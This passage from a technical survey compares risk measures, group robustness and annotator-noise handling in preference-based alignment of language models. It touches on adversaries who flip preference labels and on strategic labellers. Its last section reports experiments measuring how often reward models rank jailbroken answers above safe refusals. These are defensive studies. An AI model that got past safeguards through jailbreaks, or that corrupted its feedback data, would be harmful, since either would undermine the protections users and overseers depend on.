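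The two orders can give different values because the adversary must choose one w for all opponents if the average over opponents comes first, but can choose a different w for each opponent if it comes second. This extra freedom can lower the value but never raise it, so averaging over opponents first gives a value at least as high as the reverse order. This also holds for CVaR and entropic risk.

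The orders do agree in some cases:

- If both measures are averages, each order adds up the same numbers.
- If both are worst cases, each order finds the lowest entry in the table.
- If both are entropic with the same τ, and w is independent of the opponent, the inner logarithm cancels the outer exponential. Both orders then give −(1/τ) log E[exp(−τP(y ≻ y'' | x, w))], with the expectation over w and the opponent y'' together. In the example this is 0.38 at τ = 1.

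When CVaR is applied over both the opponents and w, the order can change the result, even with the same α. Suppose that y's chances of beating two opponents are 0.2 and 0.6 under w = 1, and 0.4 and 0 under w = 2, with both opponents and both values of w equally likely. At α = 0.75, applying CVaR over the opponents first gives 0.200, while applying it over w first gives 0.222.

The running example does not show the problem for worst-case and CVaR values, which are the same in both orders. Against every opponent, type 2 is at least as unfavourable to A as type 1 is, and type 1 is at least as unfavourable to B and C as type 2 is, so the adversary gains nothing from changing w between opponents. Entropic risk values do depend on the order. At τ = 5, taking the risk over w first lowers A's value from 0.472 to 0.420 and B's from 0.517 to 0.490, though B still ranks first.

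Which order makes sense depends on what w represents. If w is the user's identity, it stays the same across comparisons. Every user in the table then prefers y half the time, so a value of 0 does not describe any user's experience. If w is the reading of a vague instruction, it could change with each comparison. Even then, the reverse order assumes that the least favourable reading occurs against each opponent, which is very pessimistic.

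The two orders also need different data. Repeated labels on one pair help estimate the risk over w against one opponent. To average over opponents first, the developer must also know whether the people who dislike y against one opponent also dislike it against the others, so the same people have to judge several pairs.

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) takes the worst case over the opposing policy and the table of preference probabilities together, so the order doesn't matter. The adversary can choose any table whose KL divergence from the estimated one, summed over all pairs, is at most a chosen radius ρ. The risk is therefore on win rates, but over hypothetical tables rather than the preferences of actual groups. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that such a set of tables can represent variation between annotators. In the running example,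 the set needs a radius of about 1.2 to include type 2's preferences. A set that large also includes a table in which C beats B 90% of the time, although both types prefer B. The policy would then give up some performance to guard against preferences that neither type has.

The pairs share one budget, so a large change to one pair leaves less for the others. A shared budget is more realistic than a separate one for each pair, but it makes the worst case hard to compute, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximate game instead. Apart from a small error that comes from keeping probabilities away from 0 and 1, the game's value is never higher than the true worst-case value, so it still gives a valid guarantee.

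### Risk on each response or on the whole policy

Horwitz and colleagues apply the risk measure to each response separately. A developer could instead compute the policy's average win rate with each type and then take the lowest, which allows one response to make up for another. Against the uniform opponent in the running example, and with no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, B has the highest worst-case win rate of any single response, at 0.467. A policy that gives A 35% of the time and B 65% has a win rate of 0.571 with each type.

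People who use the chatbot often get this gain, since they will see both responses. Someone who asks only once sees just one, and a person in type 2 has a 35% chance of getting A, which has a win rate of only 0.267 with that type.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the minimum to the whole policy, but use rewards in place of win rates. They were motivated by a result about pooling. They prove that the distance between the pooled reward model and a group's own has a lower bound, which increases as the group becomes more distinctive or its share of the population shrinks. Their solution is to choose the policy π that maximises

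min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_u is group u's reward model and the expectation is over prompts and the policy's responses.

The groups don't need to be known in advance. Like EM-DPO, the method alternates between sorting people and fitting models, but it assigns each person entirely to the group whose reward model best explains their choices. After fitting the reward models, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

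Because this objective averages over prompts before taking the minimum, a policy can favour one group on one topic and another group on the next. If the two opponents in the table above were two prompts, and the entries were rewards, the objective would be 0.5, even though on each prompt one group gets nothing. Taking the minimum at each prompt, as Horwitz and colleagues do for w, would give 0. Averaging first is appropriate only if a gain on one topic makes up for a loss on another. For example, good answers about essay writing do little to compensate a student who never hears about the Pell Grant.

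Comparing rewards between groups is also difficult because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores can stop that group from ever counting as the worst off. The developer therefore has to choose a common zero, such as each group's reward under the reference policy. Win rates avoid this problem because they all run from 0 to 1, but they lose information about how much people care. *MPO* (2025) also objects that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute. It proposes combining preferences in a post-processing step instead.

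### Risk on prompts and response pairs

The loss that Horwitz and colleagues use can also apply a risk measure over prompts and over the sampled pairs of responses. They point out that neither use changes the solution for any prompt. A policy that satisfies the policy equation for every prompt has zero loss on every pair, however the prompts and pairs are weighted. The weights only affect which errors training corrects first.

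Applying risk over prompts therefore doesn't protect anyone from the average over w. If a response's value V is averaged over evaluators, the policy follows that average on every prompt, even those that get the most weight. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) likewise lists two separate weaknesses of standard training: the assumption that one reward model can capture diverse preferences, and the shift between the training data and the conditions of use.

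The weights do matter if the model cannot fit every prompt. Suppose a model has to apply the same shift in log-odds to two prompts. The correct shift is 1 for a prompt that makes up 90% of the data and 0 for the other. Minimising the average squared error gives a shift of 0.9, which is off by 0.1 for the common prompt and by 0.9 for the rare one. Minimising the larger of the two errors gives 0.5. A model that could treat the prompts separately would get both right under either objective.

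Limited data can have a similar effect, as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They studied group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which minimises

max over groups g of E_g[loss],

the average loss of the worst-off group. The training data record each example's group, but the model does not see the group when it makes a prediction. In one of their tasks the model predicted hair colour from photographs of celebrities, and the smallest group was blond men.

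Large networks can fit every training example almost perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so average training and group DRO have nearly the same solutions, and both can fail on new examples from a rare group. On the celebrity photographs, both classified only 41.1% of the worst group correctly. Group DRO had a large advantage once Sagawa and colleagues prevented a perfect fit by penalizing large weights more strongly or stopping training early. They also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n is the group's number of examples. This term is larger for small groups, so it pushes training to lower their loss further, because their accuracy usually falls more on new data.

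### Groups that judge the same prompts

Preference data can pose a harder problem, because no single prediction fits two groups that disagree about the same comparison. Suppose that one group prefers A to B with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A model that does not know the group predicts a probability q, and the groups' average losses are

- −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q) for the group that usually prefers A, and
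- −0.1 log q − 0.9 log(1 − q) for the group that usually prefers B.

Both losses are 0.693 at q = 0.5, and moving q in either direction raises one of them. Group DRO therefore predicts 0.5 regardless of group size. If the groups supply 70% and 30% of the labels, pooling the labels gives a prediction of 0.66, with a loss of 0.48 for the larger group and 1.01 for the smaller one.

Horwitz and colleagues describe risk over w as closely related to group DRO when the measure is a worst case or a CVaR over annotators. The two agree on this pair. A and B have the same lowest win rate, so worst-case win rates give no reason to favour either.

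Group DRO and worst-case risk on win rates give different answers when the two groups' probabilities of preferring A to B do not sum to 1. Group DRO predicts the probability closest to 0.5 within the range between the two groups' values. Worst-case risk on win rates, with an opponent that gives A and B equally often, affects the policy in the same way as a single preference probability halfway between those values.

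| Groups' probabilities of preferring A | Pooled, 70% and 30% | Group DRO | Worst-case win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

In the last row, half of the second group's members choose A, so no prediction can bring that group's loss below 0.693. Group DRO fits that group and ignores the first, even if the second group's members have no preference and would be happy with A. A group that answered every question at random would pull every prediction to 0.5. A group's loss can be high because its choices are hard to predict rather than because the model serves it badly.

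A developer can correct for this by subtracting from each group's loss the lowest loss achievable for that group. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, minimising the larger of the two differences gives a prediction of 0.76, close to the midpoint. But estimating the lowest achievable loss requires separating lasting preferences from noise.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied group DRO to preference data by minimising the worst group's DPO or IPO loss. (Their abbreviation, GRPO, is also the name of an unrelated and better-known reinforcement learning algorithm.) They also added the group to the prompt, an important change because the model can then predict 0.9 for one group and 0.1 for the other, so the groups no longer conflict. They proved that the policy that is best for each group under ordinary training is also optimal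 under the worst-group objective.

When the prompt includes the user's group, weighting groups is a form of weighting prompts and, like other prompt weighting, helps because data and models are limited. The method is therefore closer to recovering w than to placing risk on it, and the user's group must be known when the model is used. It doesn't resolve how to choose one answer that has to serve everyone.

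The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After drawing a comparison, it multiplies that group's weight by an exponential of the loss, scaled up if the group has few comparisons, and then rescales all the weights to add up to one. It updates the policy in proportion to the group's new weight, so groups that the model has fitted badly so far have more influence. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-group objective can be too conservative. They offer a compromise that minimises

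(1 − χ) × (average loss across groups) + χ × (worst group's loss),

where χ between 0 and 1 sets the balance. They expect little benefit from their method when the groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

### Robust training without group labels

An older method needs no group labels at all. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, were concerned that people whom a system serves badly stop using it. Their group then supplies less data, and the next version serves them even worse. To protect groups that nobody has identified, they minimise the worst average loss over all distributions Q near the data distribution P:

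max E_Q[loss], over all Q with E_P[(dQ/dP − 1)²] ≤ r.

The expression on the left of the constraint is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much Q reweights the data. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if every group makes up at least a share a of the population, a radius r of (1/a − 1)² ensures that no group's average loss exceeds this worst case. This radius is 5.4 when a is 30% and 81 when a is 10%. Both are larger than necessary, because a radius of 1/a − 1 is enough when a is at most one half, which gives 2.3 and 9.

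The guarantee is useful when losses vary mostly between groups and not within them. Single preference labels are a poor fit, because a label that contradicts the prediction has a high loss whether it comes from a neglected group or a careless annotator. In the running example, a radius below 0.6 is enough for the adversary to turn the labels for all three pairs into even splits. If those pairs were the whole dataset, a model trained with a radius large enough to protect type 2 would therefore predict 50% for all of them, including B against C, where both types prefer B 80% of the time. The bound on each group's loss would still hold, but the model would have learned nothing from the labels. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that noise makes the bound much looser, and leave open whether a method can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers.

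Later methods limit the adversary in more specific ways. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, extend group DRO by combining three worst cases of the DPO loss, each with its own radius:

- The adversary can change the groups' weights, but only within a set distance of their true shares. With a radius of 0.1, shares of 70% and 30% can become 60% and 40%. For groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a model that does not see the group then predicts 0.58, between the pooled 0.66 and group DRO's 0.5.
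- The adversary can change the distribution of prompts within each group, which in practice means small changes to the numerical vectors that represent them.
- The adversary can flip some of the labels. With a radius of 0.1, a model fits a pair on which a group splits 80% to 20% as if the split were 70% to 30%.

The adversary can choose which labels to flip separately for each prompt and pair. Jian and Yang call such a set of choices rectangular, and this structure makes the worst case easy to compute one step at a time. It also gives the adversary the same freedom it has when the worst w is taken against each opponent before averaging. The resulting labels may not match the preferences of any one group.

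*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends uncertainty about labels to rankings of several responses. The worst ranking for a model is the reverse of its own, so finding it only requires sorting the responses by score. Like the label-flipping in *TPO*, this makes the model rely less on the data. It protects against mistaken labels but does not identify a response that one group strongly rejects.

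Some risk-aware methods do not concern evaluators. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a risk measure at each token, the unit of text that a language model produces at each step, to stop the model from drifting too far from the reference model. Even with a very risk-averse setting, the method would therefore still average over w.

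Zou and colleagues apply risk after training, when choosing between responses that the model has already generated. They show that a score that subtracts a penalty for disagreement from a response's average rating is a worst case over a chi-squared set, the same kind of set that Hashimoto and colleagues use. For a response with ratings Z and a small enough radius r, the worst case is

E[Z] − √(r Var(Z)).

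If we use the two types' win rates as ratings in the running example, B overtakes A at a radius of about 0.43. B stays ahead of C at every radius because both types rate B higher than C, and the adversary can only change how much each type counts.

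## Comparing evaluators and separating disagreement from noise

A risk measure has to compare how well a response serves different evaluators to find the worst-off ones. Bradley-Terry rewards make this comparison unreliable because they have no fixed zero. Suppose two equally common types of evaluator follow Bradley-Terry with the rewards in the first two columns below. The last two columns show the same rewards with 5 added to both of type 2's.

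| | A | B | A, shifted | B, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Type 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In both versions, type 1 chooses A over B 88% of the time and type 2 does so 27% of the time, so we can't determine which version is right from labels, however many we collect. A's average reward is 0.5 higher than B's in both versions. Ranking by minimum reward puts B first in the original version and A first in the shifted one, and so does applying entropic risk at τ = 1 to the rewards.

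Shirali and colleagues generalize this in Proposition 3.1. They consider rules that combine each type's reward for a response into a single score. If such a rule ranks the responses in the same order for every set of rewards consistent with the labels, it must be affine, meaning that the score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the types' rewards.

The proof starts from the shift in the table. Adding a constant c(u) to all of type u's rewards leaves its choices unchanged, so f must rank responses the same way for every choice of constants. Shirali and colleagues infer that the difference in f between two responses depends only on the differences in their rewards:

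f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = ψ(r₂ − r₁).

Setting c = −r₁ gives f(r) = f(0) + ψ(r), and substituting this back shows ψ(r + Δ) = ψ(r) + ψ(Δ). If f is continuous or monotonic, ψ must be linear, so f is affine. An increasing function of an affine rule, such as the exponential of the average, also keeps the order fixed, but it ranks responses exactly as the affine rule does. The result allows the plain average but excludes max-min and Nash social welfare, which multiplies utilities.

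Zou and colleagues note that their entropic risk premium, the mean minus the entropic value, stays the same when rewards shift by a constant. This holds when the same constant is added to every type's rewards, but adding a constant to only one type's rewards changes the premium.

### What win rates keep and what they lose

Proposition 3.1 covers only rules that score a response from its own rewards. Win rates compare a response with others, so each type's constant cancels out. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, for this reason, their result does not apply to Borda count. It does not apply to the risk-adjusted win rates of Horwitz and colleagues either. Once the developer knows which evaluator gave each label, the labels directly determine each evaluator's win rate.

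Measuring rewards from a baseline can avoid the result in a similar way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) defines a person's welfare as the utility they gain compared with a random choice between the two responses. It then maximises total welfare subject to a limit on the harm to any person or group. Protecting the worst-off person is a special case. This method retains the strength of people's preferences, but it requires estimating each person's utilities, which the paper assumes are linear in known features.

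The max-min choice depends on the baseline. In the original version of the table, if the baseline always gives B, then A leaves type 2 one point below the baseline while B leaves no type below it, so max-min picks B. If the baseline always gives A, max-min picks A. Worst-case win rates similarly depend on the opponent. Against an opponent that always gives B, B has a win rate of 0.5 with both types, while A has only 0.27 with type 2. Shirali and colleagues attribute the defects of Borda count to this dependence on other responses.

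Win rates keep some information about how much people care, though not all of it. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people prefer y₂ to y₁ by half a point, and the other 10% find y₂ offensive and prefer y₁ by 10.5 points. The average reward is higher for y₁ (0.5 against −0.1), but the Borda count is higher for y₂ (0.53 against 0.47). The worst-case win rate is higher for y₁. Against an even mix of the two responses, the lowest win rate for y₁ is 0.44, among the majority, and the lowest for y₂ is 0.25, among the minority. The majority's win rate for y₁ is this high because their preference for y₂ is so slight that they still choose y₁ over it 38% of the time.

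Once people choose consistently, win rates no longer show how strong their preferences are. If the offence were ten times worse, the minority's win rate for y₂ would change by less than 0.0001. If the majority always chose y₂, however slight their preference, the two responses would tie in the worst case, as they do in the Pell Grant example.

Averaging rewards across people also requires a common unit, though not a common zero. Bradley-Terry rewards may not share a unit, because each person's reward measures the strength of their preference relative to the noise in their choices. Someone whose reward is four points higher for one of two options chooses that option 98% of the time. If they click at random on a fifth of the comparisons, they choose it 89% of the time, and the fitted difference falls to about two points. Averaging rewards therefore gives careless people less influence, while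 using the worst case over win rates can give them more.

Shirali and colleagues treat the choice of aggregation as a social and policy question that their theorem does not settle. They accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. They add that where no reward function exists, the objective may have to use choice probabilities instead.

### When carelessness sets the score

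Suppose 5% of evaluators are careless and choose at random, and a developer compares each response with one fixed opponent. Careful evaluators choose an excellent response over the opponent 90% of the time and a mediocre one 55% of the time. Careless evaluators choose either response over the opponent half the time.

| Measure over evaluators | Excellent | Mediocre |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.880 | 0.548 |
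| Entropic, τ = 5 | 0.845 | 0.547 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.525 |
| Worst case | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Both responses score 0.5 in the worst case, so optimizing for the worst case does not favor the excellent one. No response can score above 0.5 on this measure as long as one evaluator in the population chooses at random. CVaR and entropic risk still rank the responses correctly, but CVaR at α = 0.1 cuts the gap between their scores by almost half. Zou and colleagues define satisfaction as varying with both the user and the annotation noise, so their penalty applies to both.

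One remedy is to measure each group's shortfall, the difference between its win rate for a response and its highest win rate for any response, and choose the response whose largest shortfall is smallest. Careless evaluators have no shortfall under any policy, so they stop affecting the result. The largest shortfall is then 0 for the excellent response and 0.35 for the mediocre one. In the running example, this rule still picks B, whose largest shortfall is 0.30, against 0.467 for A. It also treats indifferent people sensibly, since they lose nothing under any response. But it gives too little protection to people who have a real preference and label carelessly, because noise shrinks their apparent shortfall.

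If a share ε of evaluators deliberately give false labels, they can change the average win rate by at most ε but CVaR by as much as ε/α, because CVaR can multiply a person's weight by 1/α. With 2% of evaluators and α = 0.1, the limits are 0.02 for the average and 0.2 for CVaR.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, find the same factor in a related problem. Their CVaR covers the outcomes of a system's own actions, not differences between evaluators. In each of K episodes, a person compares the system's behaviour with a fixed reference, and an adversary who has seen the true answer can flip up to C labels in total. For a reward with d features, their bound on the total loss compared with the best policy grows in proportion to

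d√(K/α) + dC/α,

apart from logarithms and constants. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 makes the part due to ordinary sampling error about three times as large and the part due to flipped labels ten times as large.

Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that depend on features it has little data on, where one false label could move the estimate furthest. It sets each weight before receiving the label. In simulations of four kinds of attack, the weighting consistently reduced the loss compared with the same method without weights. However, the model assumes one true reward function, so it cannot represent a minority that really disagrees.

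### How often people disagree

Zhang and colleagues found disagreement rates of 39% across about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% across about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. Four people judged each pair in MultiPref, and three to five judged each pair in HelpSteer2. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Agreement was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Differences of style and refusals were both common causes of disagreement in MultiPref, and 20% of the disagreements examined involved two different ways of refusing a request.

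Reward models trained on these labels scored the winning response higher by about as much on divided pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. This happened even when Zhang and colleagues trained the models on every individual label instead of the majority's choice.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to taste because they could find a sensible reason for it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a researcher could find such a reason even if one annotator had chosen at random.

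Reported disagreement rates are higher in later datasets, but they depend heavily on what counts as disagreement. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), 1,095 people gave 5,475 ratings of 1,761 prompt-response pairs on five-point scales, and the ratings of a pair differed in 85.3% of cases. Noise alone could produce a similar rate. If everyone agreed on the true score but gave it only half the time, and otherwise gave a score one point above or below it with equal probability, three raters would differ 84% of the time.

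How much evaluators disagree also depends on the responses they compare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that responses sampled independently from language models tend to express similar values, so people with different values have little to disagree about. When an AI judge chose between such responses according to a given value, training on its choices barely moved a model towards that value. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values fixed this, and most fine-tuned models then won about 70 to 90% of comparisons against the original.

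The researchers used this technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people labeled each of 2,582 prompts. Ten labels per prompt is a large improvement on one, but a group that makes up 10% of annotators would still be missing from about a third of random samples of ten.

Averages can be stable even when individual judgments are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and compared the average preferences in each. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements were labeled and 0.966 when they were not. Because independent errors cancel in an average over many people but not in a minimum, high reliability of this kind supports averaging but does not show that the data are good enough to estimate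 a worst case.

### Which disagreements last

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that disagreement about whether one sentence implies another persists as more raters are added, and that noise alone cannot explain this disagreement. When raters must choose between two responses, persistent disagreement alone does not rule out noise.

Repeated answers can separate noise from lasting disagreement if several people judge the same pair. MultiPref has several people per pair but only one judgement from each. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people judged pairs twice, but each person saw answers to their own queries. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a dataset about how robots should act around people, every participant answers the same 20 scenarios twice. To combine answers across people, the paper weights each participant by the share of their decisions that were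 the same both times.

The available measurements suggest that individual error is large. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated a set of images again after six months, and the weighted kappa between the two sets of ratings was 0.54. Most changes were a single step on the scale. Because only one person was retested, the result is weak evidence of how consistent other people are.

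Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets with 100-point scales for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical items. In PRISM, where people rated language models' responses in conversation, 136 of 683 such pairs (19.9%) differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, the figure was 35.7%, but this overstates the error because four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in meaning. On the three pairs that meant the same, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points.

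Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 large changes in PRISM that involved an identical prompt and response. They judged that 25 concerned content that gave no basis for a preference, such as greetings, and that in 14 the person had formed a view on the spot. They attributed only one to a real but unsettled preference. These are their own classifications of cases already selected for inconsistency, so they do not show what share of all labels is noise.

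The same data contain lasting differences between annotators. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the harm dataset, found that ratings depended on the annotator as well as the prompt, and that models adapted to individual annotators predicted ratings significantly better than models of the consensus.

Records of who gave each label help separate disagreement from noise, because shared views produce patterns across many items and careless errors usually do not. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates variation due to difficult items from variation due to individual annotators and to particular pairs of annotators. In its case study on sentence meaning, some pairs consistently agreed and others consistently disagreed. But a stable pattern may be only a habit. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that four annotators differed in how often they used each label,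 which could reflect different readings of the instructions. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that developers should release individual annotations so that others can investigate such questions.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreement between groups. On synthetic data with such disagreement, it recovered the true labels better than traditional aggregation methods. The method can help keep annotators in a minority from being scored as careless, but only if the recorded backgrounds are related to the disagreement.

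Removing inconsistent annotators can shift the result in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and that filtering out the inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. Part of the effect could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer cannot use those traits to screen for it.

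Written reasons can reveal which standard a person applied, which repeated labels cannot. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of Community Alignment's comparisons. One praised a response for "recognizing each child develops at their own pace", which shows that they read it and what they valued. But a person can invent a reason after choosing, so an explanation is evidence of a real preference but not proof.

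### Who counts as a group

If the developer defines groups broadly, a group's win rate is an average that can hide a badly served minority. *CommunityBench* (2026) contains 12,149 questions from 6,919 communities, with an average of four options per question. On average, members of a community disagreed about as much as if they had split evenly among three options (a mean entropy of 1.54 bits). Protecting each community as a whole would still average over most of that disagreement.

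Dividing evaluators into narrow groups makes the estimates noisy again, because each group has fewer labels. Suppose that a developer asks 25 people from each of 20 groups for one label on the same pair, and that everyone in every group prefers the first response with probability 0.6. The lowest of the 20 estimated win rates would be about 0.42 on average, so at least one group would typically appear to prefer the second response even though none does.

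*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) shows how this can happen with real data. Researchers compared how members of online communities and outsiders judged posts about well-being. In a forum for fathers, members had 2.6 times the odds of calling a post distressed (p = 0.018). The difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for their six comparisons, and they found no reliable community-specific effect. A developer who took the minimum over groups would have acted on the largest difference without this correction.

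A developer could choose the groups before looking at the labels and require a minimum size. In CVaR, α sets a minimum size without naming any groups. But a minimum size may exclude the people who motivate Horwitz and colleagues' work, such as the few users most vulnerable to manipulation. If one user in a thousand belongs to the group, a developer would need to recruit about 400,000 people at random to find the 400 or so members needed for a reasonably precise win rate. For groups this small, the developer would have to recruit members deliberately or measure the harm another way.

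Inferring evaluator types from labels avoids having to choose categories, but a method such as EM-DPO may group careless evaluators into a type of their own. Neither inferred types nor chosen categories can protect people absent from the data. For example, all PluriHarms annotators live in the United States, so a worst case computed over them excludes people who live elsewhere.

### Exaggerating to gain protection

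Borda count already gives annotators a reason to misreport, and scoring each response by its lowest win rate across groups can give a small group a much stronger one. Suppose that 95% of people choose A over B 90% of the time, while the other 5% choose B 60% of the time. Against an even mix of A and B, the lowest win rate across the two groups is 0.45 for A and 0.30 for B. If the minority pretend that they always prefer B, A's lowest win rate falls to 0.25, below B's. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the share of A in the policy changes as follows.

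| Measure over evaluators | Honest labels | Minority exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| Worst case | 82% | 38% |

CVaR limits the gain because the minority makes up only a quarter of the worst-off fifth.

Rewards leave more room for exaggeration than win rates because they can grow much larger. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, that is, some people can get a policy they like better by misreporting. It also shows that, under a method that maximises a cautious estimate of average reward, one dishonest person can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

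Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method, meaning one that no labeller can gain from manipulating, achieves at most 1/k of the best average reward in the worst case. The proof uses the classic voting theorem that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

One compromise estimates each person's reward weights separately and takes the median of each weight. Someone whose weight is already above the median gains nothing by reporting a higher one. The method is approximately strategyproof, and its policy approaches the best one as the numbers of people and labels grow. This requires that a policy can adjust each feature independently of the others, which is a strong assumption for text.

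Wojtowicz and colleagues limit each person's report to a vote for one of the two responses on each query, so that exaggerating gains nothing. They prove that this is strategyproof if more votes for a response never make it less likely to win. They also consider following the preferences of one person drawn at random, which in the example would give A 95% of the time and B 5%. Both rules ignore how strong the preferences are, so a developer who wants to know how much people care has to accept some risk of exaggeration.

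Checks for carelessness can make the problem worse. An honest member of the minority in the example gives the same answer twice only 52% of the time, while one who exaggerates always does. A developer who weights people by their consistency would therefore give the exaggerator about twice as much influence.

How much this matters depends on who supplies the labels. Paid annotators who see random prompts and do not know how a developer will combine their answers have little to gain from exaggerating. Visitors to a public voting site, or members of a group that a developer has promised to protect, may have much more to gain.

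## What the experiments show about risk aversion

In experiments, risk measures have often improved the worst results while barely lowering the average. But "worst" can mean the least satisfied evaluators, the hardest prompts or the strongest opposing responses, so not all of these experiments concern the hidden variable w. The table lists what varied in each experiment, whether the method could observe it, and where the method applied the risk measure.

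| Experiment | What varied | Observed? | Where the method applied risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Labelling criterion | No | Learned distribution of scores for each response |
| Zou and colleagues, human ratings | Rater | Yes | Ratings of each response |
| Zou and colleagues, reward models | Wording of the response | Yes | Scores of reworded copies |
| Horwitz and colleagues, main results | Opposing response | Yes | Win probabilities against sampled opponents |
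| Horwitz and colleagues, group variants | Severity of harm | Yes | Training loss at each severity level |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Group of users | No, inferred from labels | Average reward of each group |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Group of users | Yes | Training loss of each group |

### Mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels

In the HH-RLHF dataset, half the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on both halves without indicating which criterion each label reflected. They suspected that this mixture made chatbots easier to jailbreak (trick into giving harmful answers), because a jailbroken answer is usually more "helpful" than a refusal.

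The experiment used a set of known jailbreak prompts, each with one safe response and one jailbroken response. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the reward model scores the jailbroken response higher. The experiment also measured how often each model agreed with people's choices on held-out helpfulness comparisons.

| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
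|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last four rows use distributional preference learning, whose r² statistic had already detected the mixture.

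The 0.01 quantile is the score that a response falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution it equals the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, so a response with a wide spread of scores needs a much higher mean to rank first.

Switching from the mean to the quantile cut the jailbreak rate by 10.2 percentage points in the mean-and-variance version and by 18.7 in the categorical one. Both versions had higher jailbreak rates than standard training when scored by the mean, so the net improvements over standard training were 4.8 and 11.7 points. Helpfulness accuracy ended about two points below standard training in both. In the categorical version, switching to the quantile did not lower accuracy, which was already two points below standard training when scored by the mean.

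If the model had learned the two criteria perfectly, each response would have two equally likely scores, and any quantile below 0.5 would be the lower score, which is the worst case over w. But a refusal gets its lower score on helpfulness and a jailbroken answer gets its lower score on harmlessness, so their ranking depends on how the model places the two criteria on one scale. As with the rewards of two types of evaluator, adding a constant to every score for one criterion can reverse the ranking by minimum without changing any label. The method worked on these data, but it could fail on others if the model learns a less favourable scale.

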